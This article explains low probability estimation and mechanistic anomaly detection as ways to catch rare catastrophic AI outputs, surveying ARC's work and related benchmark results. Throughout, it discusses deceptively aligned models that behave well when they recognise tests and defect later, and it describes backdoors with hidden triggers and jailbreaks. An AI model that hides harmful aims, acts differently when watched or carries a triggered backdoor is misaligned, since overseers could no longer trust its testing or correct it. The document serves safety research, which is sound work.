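# Mechanistic anomaly detection and its use alongside estimates of catastrophic output probability

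## What problem do the two methods address?

Low probability estimation and mechanistic anomaly detection are AI safety techniques that address models that almost always behave well but on rare occasions behave very badly. Low probability estimation estimates how often a model will produce some kind of bad output when that output is too rare to appear in a feasible number of tests. Mechanistic anomaly detection examines individual inputs and flags those for which the model produces its output through an unusual internal process.

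Much of the theory behind both methods comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes its reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract. Christiano returned to lead it in 2026, as he announced in *Returning to ARC*.

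Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to lower its average error over many examples. A failure on one input in ten million barely changes this average, so training does little to remove it.

### The engineering assistant

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) works with a toy scenario. Users give a powerful AI engineering assistant a project description, and it suggests an action. Its developers want help with all sorts of projects, but the assistant must never suggest an action that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The set-up has three parts:

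- $M$ is the model, and $M(x)$ is the action it suggests for the project description $x$.
- $D$ is the input distribution, a specified source of random inputs. It could be ordinary customer requests, or whatever a team of testers produces when it tries to make $M$ misbehave.
- $C$ is the catastrophe detector, a function that takes an output of $M$ and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if not.

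The quantity that matters is the probability that a random input leads to a catastrophe:

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

ARC uses "catastrophic" only for behavior that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic in this sense.

Developers can use $C$ while training and testing $M$, but ARC assumes that running it on every later output to block the bad ones would take too much computation. A good $C$ might be a group of AI systems that investigate each suggestion at length, and so might take far longer to run than $M$. Blocking an output could also be catastrophic in some high-stakes situations, because there is no safe action to fall back on.

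ARC assumes that a good $C$ exists but admits that it does not know how to build one. By default, it pictures $C$ as a weaker, trusted AI system with extra time to examine each suggestion and question $M$ about it. A much more capable $M$ might still find a harmful action that the weaker system has no chance of recognizing.

### Why testing misses rare failures

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is to draw inputs from $D$, run the model and count the failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave each estimation method they tested a budget of $2^{16}$, or 65,536, runs of the model. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 10 million. Then the expected number of failures in a test of that size is

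$$65{,}536 \times 10^{-7} \approx 0.0066,$$

and more than 99 such tests in 100 would find nothing. Now release the assistant and let people use it a billion times. The expected number of catastrophes is $10^9 \times 10^{-7} = 100$.

A test with no failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Zero failures in 65,536 runs therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 1 in 22,000. A model with a rate just below that would produce about 46,000 catastrophes in a billion uses. Wu and Hilton point out that the count is almost always zero whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

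More samples help, but the number needed grows in proportion to $1/p$. This can be manageable for a small model. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for every pairing of model and input distribution to get true values to check their methods against, but their models had at most four layers. Brute-force sampling becomes impractical when the model is large, $C$ is slow and the tolerable failure rate is well below 1 in 10 million.

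A behavior too rare to show up in testing can still matter, partly because a deployed model may handle far more requests than it did in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of a model that responds safely throughout a small beta test but later reveals dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain.

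The other half of the problem is that $p$ is calculated for a particular input distribution $D$, and real users' inputs may not resemble it. If a change in how people use the assistant makes catastrophic inputs a thousand times more common, the expected number of catastrophes rises from 100 to 100,000. People who write "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, deliberately cause this kind of change. It can also happen without an attacker, when a model has learned an aim that matched the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations.

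### The gap that adversarial training leaves

The common remedy is adversarial training. A red team (people or programs that try to make the model fail) searches for inputs with $C(M(x)) = 1$, and the developers train $M$ until those inputs no longer cause a catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an idealized version in which one process adjusts $D$ to raise the probability $p$ while another adjusts $M$ to lower it.

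This deals with the failures that the search finds. Wu and Hilton note that the protection generally transfers poorly from one search method to another, so a model that withstands one kind of attack may fail against another. Users will try inputs that the red team never considered, and some will search harder than the red team could. Once the search stops finding catastrophic inputs, the red team cannot tell whether the model has none or has a few that are very well hidden.

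ARC suggests treating the red team as a random process that produces inputs, that is, as an input distribution $D$. A red team that found nothing this month still had some probability of finding something, and that probability is well defined even if the search never succeeds. The aim is to estimate it without waiting for a success.

ARC worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well in training so that it can act on those aims later. A deceptively aligned engineering assistant would avoid suggesting doomsday devices as long as it classified its inputs as tests. Searching harder for harmful behavior doesn't obviously help, since the model's behavior depends on whether it recognizes the search. Models already commonly recognize tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK government testing in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified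 evaluations 80 percent of the time.

ARC argues for estimation on the grounds that even a very good deceptive model will sometimes mistake a test for the real thing. Those mistakes may be far too rare for a red team to find, but they still give the deceptive model a higher catastrophe rate than an honest one, because catastrophic actions are complicated and an honest model would almost never take one by accident. The estimate therefore only has to be precise enough to distinguish a model that would almost never act catastrophically from one that would do so on purpose under some conditions. The argument assumes that $D$ gives some weight to inputs on which the deceptive model would make this mistake, and that $C$ would classify the result as catastrophic.

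Researchers can't obtain a deceptively aligned model on demand, so they often study backdoors instead. A backdoor is hidden behavior in a model that is set off by a particular input feature, called the trigger. For instance, someone with access to the assistant's training data might teach it to specify a dangerously weak beam whenever a project description contains a certain part number. The assistant would handle every other description as before, so ordinary tests would show nothing wrong.

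ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* treats backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The trigger corresponds to whatever would convince a deceptive model that it was time to stop cooperating. Backdoors are useful in experiments because the experimenter knows which inputs carry the trigger, and so can measure how well a detector works. The analogy is imperfect, since an attacker inserts a backdoor deliberately, while deceptive alignment would arise from training itself.

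### A number before use and a verdict during use

Low probability estimation takes $M$, $D$ and $C$ and returns an estimate of $p$ before the model goes into use, with far less computation than sampling would need. Some methods search for failing inputs and then correct the estimate for the bias the search introduces, while others extrapolate from the model's internal numbers and need no failing example. Either way, the result describes a population of inputs, so an estimate of 1 in 10 million doesn't identify the failing inputs.

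Mechanistic anomaly detection checks individual cases while the model is running. It uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output, and a trusted set of inputs on which developers know or assume that the model behaves normally. An anomaly detector $A$ takes a new input and its activations, and returns 1 to flag the case or 0 to pass it. The method doesn't require developers to define catastrophe, but it also doesn't estimate how often the model fails.

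The two methods answer different weaknesses of the adversarial training scheme in *Competing with sampling*. One weakness is that sampling is hopelessly slow at measuring $p$ when catastrophes are rare, and estimation is meant to replace it. The other is that a model more capable than $C$ could work out how to get a catastrophic output past it. ARC hopes that anomaly detection would catch this, by flagging cases in which $C$ returned 0 for an unusual reason. (Its standard illustration is a diamond in a vault, which can appear safe on camera because it is there or because a thief has tampered with the camera.)

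*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which the model performs well by its training measure, but for a different reason than the one that explains its good average performance. The paper's example is a financial assistant that normally scores well because it makes good financial decisions, but on one input scores well by running a money-laundering scheme that the scoring doesn't detect. The request behind that scheme could look entirely routine, so ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that are unlike the rest, might miss it.

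A model can also handle an unusual input through its normal mechanism. If an engineering assistant received a request for a footbridge written half in Latin and half in Morse code, nothing like it would appear in the trusted set. But if the assistant decoded the text and then did its usual load calculations, the mechanism behind its answer would be the normal one. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) makes the general point that a model may behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on outliers.

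Working detectors don't make this distinction as clearly. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on a model's internal features to flag test cases that differ substantially from the training environment. The Latin-and-Morse request would presumably change those features too, at least in the layers that decode it, so such a detector might well flag it.

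### How to score a detector

Two rates describe a detector's performance: the detection rate, which is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of good cases it flags. Most detectors score how unusual each case is and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

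Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without picking a threshold. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two bad cases score 9 and 4, and three good cases score 5, 3 and 1. The bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

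When bad inputs are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can flag far more harmless inputs than bad ones. For the assistant with 100 catastrophic inputs in a billion, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 99 of the 100, along with about 10 million harmless requests.

### One theory behind both

ARC proposed the two methods as uses of a single idea, the heuristic explanation. A heuristic explanation is an account of why a model shows some behavior, derived from the model's weights. It is looser than a proof and can be revised when someone notices more structure. Mathematicians already reason this way. Christiano and colleagues give the example of estimating how many primes lie between $e^N$ and $e^N + 1000N$, where $N$ is a billion. About one in a billion numbers of that size is prime, so the interval should contain about 1,000 primes. Proving even loose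 bounds on the count might be infeasible, but the estimate is good unless the primes follow some undiscovered pattern.

Both methods can be described using a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and an explanation and returns a best guess of the quantity. For low probability estimation, it takes an explanation of how $M$ and $C$ work and estimates the average of $C(M(x))$ over $D$. For anomaly detection, it takes an explanation of why $M$ does well on normal data and estimates how well $M$ should do on one new input. If the estimate is that $M$ should do badly but $M$ does well, something outside the explanation produced the good result, and the input is a mechanistic anomaly.

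No such general estimator exists yet, and ARC has not pursued its two uses equally. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher puts estimating the probability of catastrophic failure at the center of ARC's plan. The researcher lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is mostly on hold, and says nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

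## How is the probability of a catastrophic output estimated in advance?

The goal is to estimate $p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1]$, the probability that the model $M$ produces a catastrophic output on a random input from $D$. An estimator may use the definition of $D$ and the weights of $M$, but it must use far fewer than $1/p$ runs of the model.

Since nobody has a good $C$ yet, researchers practice on simpler properties. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a small language model outputs a particular target token (a word or piece of a word). Their models compute a score, or logit, for each of 48,262 tokens and output the token with the highest logit. $C(M(x))$ is 1 when that token is the target.

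They used three transformers, the standard type of language model, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. Each distribution picks every token of an input independently. One produces hexadecimal strings, another produces unconnected English words, and a third produces capitals and punctuation after "He screamed:". For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens whose true rates, measured with $2^{32}$ samples, lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The hexadecimal distribution had only 159 and 135 such tokens on the two larger models. With the budget of $2^{16}$ model runs, plain sampling would produce even the most common of these tokens less than once on average.

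### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution $Q$, under which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight that undoes the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\, C(M(x))\right].$$

Suppose a certain part number occurs in one project description in a million, and the engineering assistant fails on a tenth of the descriptions that contain it and on no others. The true failure rate is then 1 in 10 million. Let $Q$ be the same distribution as $D$, except that half of its descriptions contain the part number. Out of 1,000 draws from $Q$, about 500 contain it and about 50 of those fail. Each failure gets the weight $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$, so the estimate is $50 \times 2 \times 10^{-6} / 1{,}000 = 10^{-7}$, which matches the true rate. Sampling directly from $D$ would have taken tens of millions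 of draws.

The hard part is finding $Q$. The formula holds for any $Q$ that gives some probability to every failing input, but an estimate from a small sample reflects only the failures that were drawn. If the assistant had a second weakness, triggered by the name of a rare alloy and responsible for most of its failures, the 1,000 draws above would almost certainly miss it and the estimate would still be near 1 in 10 million.

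Wu and Hilton built $Q$ in two ways. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) scores every possible token at every position by its gradient, which approximates how much the target's logit would rise if that token were placed there. It then makes high-scoring tokens more likely, draws a new batch of inputs, updates the scores and repeats, for 256 batches of 256 inputs. Because ITGIS chooses the token at each position separately, it can miss combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same.

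Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations. It takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time. It uses the gradient to propose each change, then accepts or rejects the change so that the walk visits inputs in proportion to $D(x)\exp(M_t(x)/T)$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit and $T$ controls how strongly the walk favors high logits. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

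Both methods search for bad inputs, so they fail when those inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random, which gives $2^{-256}$.

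### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Activation extrapolation doesn't need a single failing input. It fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs and reads the rare event's probability from the tail. Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which works as follows:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations just before the step that computes the logits.
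2. Whiten these activation vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target token, and call its direction $d$. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest vector to produce the target.
4. Split each of the $n$ vectors into a part $a_i$ along $d$ and a remainder $b_i$.
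5. Treat the two parts as independent, pair every $a_i$ with every $b_j$, and return the fraction of the $n^2$ sums $a_i + b_j$ that would produce the target.

With $n = 65{,}536$ this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activation vectors, the same as the number of real inputs used to obtain the true values. For a given $b_j$, the values of $a$ that produce the target form a single interval, so the algorithm can sort the $a_i$ once and look up how many fall inside it instead of checking each vector.

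For example, suppose the target appears only when $a$ and $b$ are both unusually large. Each is large independently on one input in 10,000, so the true rate is $10^{-8}$. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain about six or seven with a large $a$ and about six or seven with a large $b$, but almost certainly none with both. Recombining every sampled $a$ with every sampled $b$ gives about 4.3 billion pairs, and both values are large in about 43 of them. The estimate is therefore $43 / (4.3 \times 10^9) = 10^{-8}$, which matches the true rate.

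This advantage depends on the two parts contributing about equally. With an even split, QLD needs around $p^{-1/2}$ samples to get a positive estimate, or about 32,000 when $p = 10^{-9}$. If $b$ matters twice as much as $a$, it needs around $p^{-5/9}$, or 100,000. If only one part matters, recombination doesn't help and QLD needs a billion samples, as many as plain sampling.

The other weakness is the independence assumption. Whitening removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If a large $a$ never occurred together with a large $b$ in the example above, the true rate would be zero and QLD would still return $10^{-8}$. This assumption seems to limit QLD in practice. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, it improved for a while and then leveled off at a worse score than importance sampling. More samples would have fixed errors caused by an uneven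 split, but not those caused by wrongly assuming independence.

### The Itakura–Saito loss and the first ranking

Ordinary squared error is useless for comparing these methods, because an estimate of $10^{-6}$ for a true rate of $10^{-9}$ has a tiny squared error even though it is a thousand times too high. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

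$$L(p, \hat p) = \frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. A tenfold underestimate has a loss of $10 - 2.3 - 1 = 6.7$, while a tenfold overestimate has a loss of only $0.1 + 2.3 - 1 = 1.4$. For hundredfold errors, the losses are 94.4 and 3.6 respectively. This asymmetry suits safety work, where missing a danger is usually worse than exaggerating it. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that when the true probability is uncertain, reporting its expected value minimizes the expected loss.

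An estimate of zero receives an infinite loss, and several methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve, $x \mapsto ax^c + b$, before scoring them. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions. The constant is the best single guess for all tokens and stands in for plain sampling. Gaussian Logit Difference, a simple baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

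| Method | Searches for bad inputs? | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | No | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | No | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | No | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | Yes | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | Yes | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best on all three models, with ITGIS ahead on the one-layer model and MHIS ahead on the larger two. Wu and Hilton attribute this difference to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens. None of the methods is very accurate. An estimator would score 1.48 if every estimate were about four times too low, or about eleven times too high. Scores also varied a lot around the averages. On the four-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 on one distribution and 2.30 on another.

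### A different loss, a different ranking

Parulekar and Liu object to the fitted curve because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which someone estimating a real model's failure rate wouldn't have. The curve also hides a serious defect, since its constant $b$ replaces every zero with a reasonable-looking small number.

Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates:

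$$B(p, \hat p) = \int_p^{\hat p} \frac{s - p}{(s + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, ds.$$

The small shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite. Setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the loss is nearly symmetric, so a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3.0 after rescaling for the size of $p$.

They also introduced an estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. A probability of $10^{-8}$, for instance, is the product of eight conditional probabilities of $1/10$. The method starts with a population of activation vectors and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. It sets a threshold within the current range of scores, records the fraction of vectors above it, and replaces the rest with copies of those vectors.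 It then moves the copies at random, while keeping their scores above the threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold until the target has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the recorded fractions.

GA-AMLS searches among activations, which avoids the difficulty of finding a failing text but risks counting activations that no text could produce. It also has to assume a shape for the distribution of activations. Parulekar and Liu fitted a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution that treats the whitened coordinates as independent, which is another form of the independence assumption that causes problems for QLD.

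On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with the nearly symmetric loss and no fitted curve, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD beat GA-AMLS with a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, because QLD tends to estimate too high, especially for the rarest tokens. ITGIS and MHIS often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and returned zero.

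This considerably weakens the case for importance sampling. It ranked first when the scoring compensated for its estimates of zero, but those estimates occurred on the rarest tokens, which are the benchmark's closest equivalent to a catastrophic output. QLD tends to overestimate, which might be welcome in a safety audit, though an estimate that is always too high would eventually lead developers to reject safe models.

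The benchmark's reference probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a true rate of $10^{-9}$ should appear only about four times in $2^{32}$ samples, so Parulekar and Liu put the standard error of its measured rate at about 48%. That is still small compared with the estimators' errors. The bigger limitation is that all of these results concern single tokens from models with at most four layers.

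### Rare outputs from an ordinary prompt

Wu and Hilton's models always output the highest-scoring token, so the only randomness is in the input. Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, which means that the same prompt can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt:

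$$r(x) = \Pr[C(y) = 1], \quad \text{where } y \text{ is a random output of } M \text{ on } x.$$

Researchers first showed that safety-trained models give harmful answers often enough to matter. They gave five of these models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and used another model to judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

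Their estimator again uses importance sampling, this time on outputs. It requires a version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, which they made by activation steering. They subtracted the model's average activations on safe examples from its average activations on unsafe ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model wrote. They weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the steered one. Too much steering makes this ratio vary widely, so they also blended the two models' token probabilities, or used the steered model for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest.

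Angell and colleagues' method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$ from 500 answers. It searches for bad outputs for a fixed prompt. Unlike the single-token methods, it works on whole answers and on models with billions of parameters, but Angell and colleagues could only check it against plain sampling at rates far higher than those in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

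The overall failure rate $p$ is the average of $r(x)$ over $D$, so one could in principle estimate $r(x)$ for many prompts and average. But $r(x)$ varies enormously between similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to evade the safety training. For Phi-4, one rewording of a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. Taking 10,000 plain samples is far too few to check the lower figure, but plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful answers sooner.

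Angell and colleagues deal with this variation by estimating $r(x)$ for a sample of prompts and using the results to predict the worst case among new ones. If a fraction $F(\tau)$ of prompts have $r(x)$ of at most $\tau$, then the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. Using 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted this chance well for the other 70%. The prediction assumes that the new prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, so it wouldn't reveal a trigger that no prompt in the sample resembled. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't write out their reasoning first.

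### Estimating without samples

ARC wants estimates that come from analyzing the weights. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the simplest version, in which the estimator treats $M$ and $C$ as one long network. It starts with the input distribution $D$, approximates the distribution of the activations after the first layer, uses that to approximate the next layer's, and continues to the output. The estimate of $p$ is the probability that the final distribution gives to the output 1. If every distribution is Gaussian, the estimator only has to track means and covariances.

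*Competing with sampling* gives an example of how such an analysis could reduce the number of runs needed to estimate $p$. Suppose $C$ returns 1 only when three conditions hold, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. If each holds on one in a million inputs, then $p = 10^{-18}$. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

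However, modeling one layer at a time has a basic flaw, which ARC demonstrates with a two-layer network. Let $h$ be a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half, in a pattern that looks random. The first layer takes $x$ and outputs the pair $(x, h(x))$. The second layer receives this pair as $(x, y)$, computes $h(x)$ again, and outputs 1 if the result equals $y$. Since $y$ is $h(x)$, the network always outputs 1.

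After the first layer, the estimator has distributions for $x$ and $y$, but $h$ is too complicated for it to represent how $y$ depends on $x$, so it treats $y$ as a separate coin flip. At the second layer, it treats $h(x)$ as another coin flip. Two independent coin flips match half the time, so it estimates 0.5 when the true probability is 1. If the second layer instead output 1 when the two values differed, the estimate would still be 0.5, but the true probability would be 0.

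The estimator can fix this by noticing that both layers compute the same function and treating $h(x)$ as one coin flip that appears twice. That requires a model of all the layers together, which creates another problem. If the joint distribution includes only combinations of activations that some real input could produce, it amounts to a distribution over real inputs. It can then give a nonzero estimate only by including a real failing input, so the estimator has to search for one again. If the distribution also includes impossible combinations, any part of the network that checks for inconsistencies will seem to fail sometimes, though it never does. ARC concluded that estimates should probably come from summary statistics of the activations, without committing to a full distribution.

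Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, made this work for one class of networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a neural network in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result. Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks statistics called cumulants through the layers. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The method uses an exact formula to compute how each matrix multiplication changes the cumulants, and approximates the effect of the nonlinear function with a series of polynomials.

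Wu and colleagues proved that this method beats sampling for random weights, Gaussian inputs and a fixed number of layers when the network is wide enough. To reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in a network of width $n$, sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ and their best algorithm takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided that the error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial nonlinearities, but the experiments mostly used ReLU, which is more common. In networks of width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times more accurate than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more accurate with four, using the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version was less accurate than sampling.

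They also tested rare events by changing the last layer so that it returned 1 only when its input exceeded 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000, 100 times rarer than those samples could detect. It outperformed the other methods they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times too rare for sampling to detect. The method does not search for a bad input or run the network on any input.

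Estimation is much harder for a trained network, because training gives the weights structure that random weights lack. ARC had warned that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its catastrophe rate. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem, along with inputs known only through examples.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's broader bet is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture set out in *Competing with sampling*. It covers any function $M_\theta(c, x)$ with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a context that picks out a question about the network. In the notation of the earlier sections, $M_\theta$ is the model and catastrophe detector combined. The principle holds that for every architecture there is an estimator $G$, and for every choice of weights an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a constant multiple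 of the weights, such that $G$ takes no more time than running $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples and its error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the error that sampling would have with $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The context is included because without it the explanation could simply contain the answer.

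$G$ must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC hasn't managed to define formally. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the working rule that an estimate should never rely on the assumption that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network with $n$-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, and the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling estimator would return 1 for the average output, while a mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^n$, because the tests cover only 100 inputs and there is no structural reason to expect the others to be similar. This is a sensible way to treat a model that might behave well only on the inputs people test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

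Matching the accuracy of sampling wouldn't be enough to measure catastrophe rates. With a true rate of 1 in 10 million and 65,536 samples, the formula allows a typical error of about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 12 times the rate itself, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. It also hopes to build the explanation during training by recording structure as it forms, using an amount of compute comparable to the training itself.

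The evidence so far comes mostly from random objects. ARC has solved the problem for intersections of random half-spaces and for wide random MLPs, and in 2025 it reported partial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and feed it to an estimator.

### How much does an estimate have to know?

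David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, doubts that any of these methods will scale to the questions that matter. One objection in Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* is that some of the necessary information isn't in the model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the three are independent, they occur together with probability $(2/10{,}000)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, the probability is $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 25 million times higher. The right answer depends on how people write prompts, which analyzing the weights won't necessarily reveal.

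ARC replies that an estimate needs only the information available to the model. If the weights encode a link between untruth and unkindness, a good explanation should include it, and if they don't, the model can't use the link either. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates this with a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input solves a certain logic puzzle, made of many clauses that must all hold at once. Counting the solutions exactly is infeasible. But if the clauses were chosen at random and a random input satisfies each with probability 7/8, the average probability of catastrophe across puzzles with 100 clauses is $(7/8)^{100}$, or about 1.6 in a million. That estimate would be much too low if training had picked a puzzle with unusually many solutions. ARC argues that the training process would then have had the information needed to pick that puzzle, and an estimator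 that followed the training could use the same information.

Matolcsi finds this position reasonable but thinks it gives up more ordinary uses of estimation. A model probably contains no information, in any sense, about how often users will happen to provoke it into some strange misbehavior, so developers couldn't learn that frequency from an estimate that only has to match the model's own information.

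*A Mike's-Eye View* proposes a newer approach, which is to learn about the inputs from samples and use mechanistic analysis only for the model. The reason for the split is that training has optimized the model to look good, and possibly to fool people, while nobody has optimized the world's data that way. Sampling would help with correlations that appear in the available data. It is less clear how much it would help with three rare properties that never appear together in the sample, since the estimator would still have to extrapolate. ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

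Matolcsi's other main objection concerns long outputs. An example is the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a vast number of unlikely ways, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what is on the internet.

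Angell and colleagues show that it is possible to estimate the probability of a whole harmful answer. Their method doesn't list the ways a model could reach such an answer. Instead, it samples some of them from a steered model and weights the samples to correct for the steering. But because it has to produce the harmful output, on a prompt that someone has already chosen, it doesn't help with ARC's plan to estimate the probability without ever seeing a failure.

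ARC also answers the long-output objection by appealing to what the model knows, and here Matolcsi disputes the reply itself. "What the model knows" could mean probabilities implicit in the weights, or in the training process that shaped them, but Matolcsi says a year at ARC wasn't enough to understand what this means for the ChatGPT example. It could also mean a scheming model's own estimate of how often its signal to act will appear. That idea is clear, but the estimate would be a belief the model holds while planning. Getting a model to reveal its beliefs is a separate unsolved problem, and pushing distributions through layers seems to be the wrong tool for it.

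These objections predate the results of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues. At the time, Matolcsi could fairly describe ARC's record on estimation as one method that performed worse than importance sampling and one mathematical result in a toy setting. Cumulant propagation clearly outperforms sampling on random MLPs with Gaussian inputs, but that setting has no long outputs or real-world data, so the result answers neither objection.

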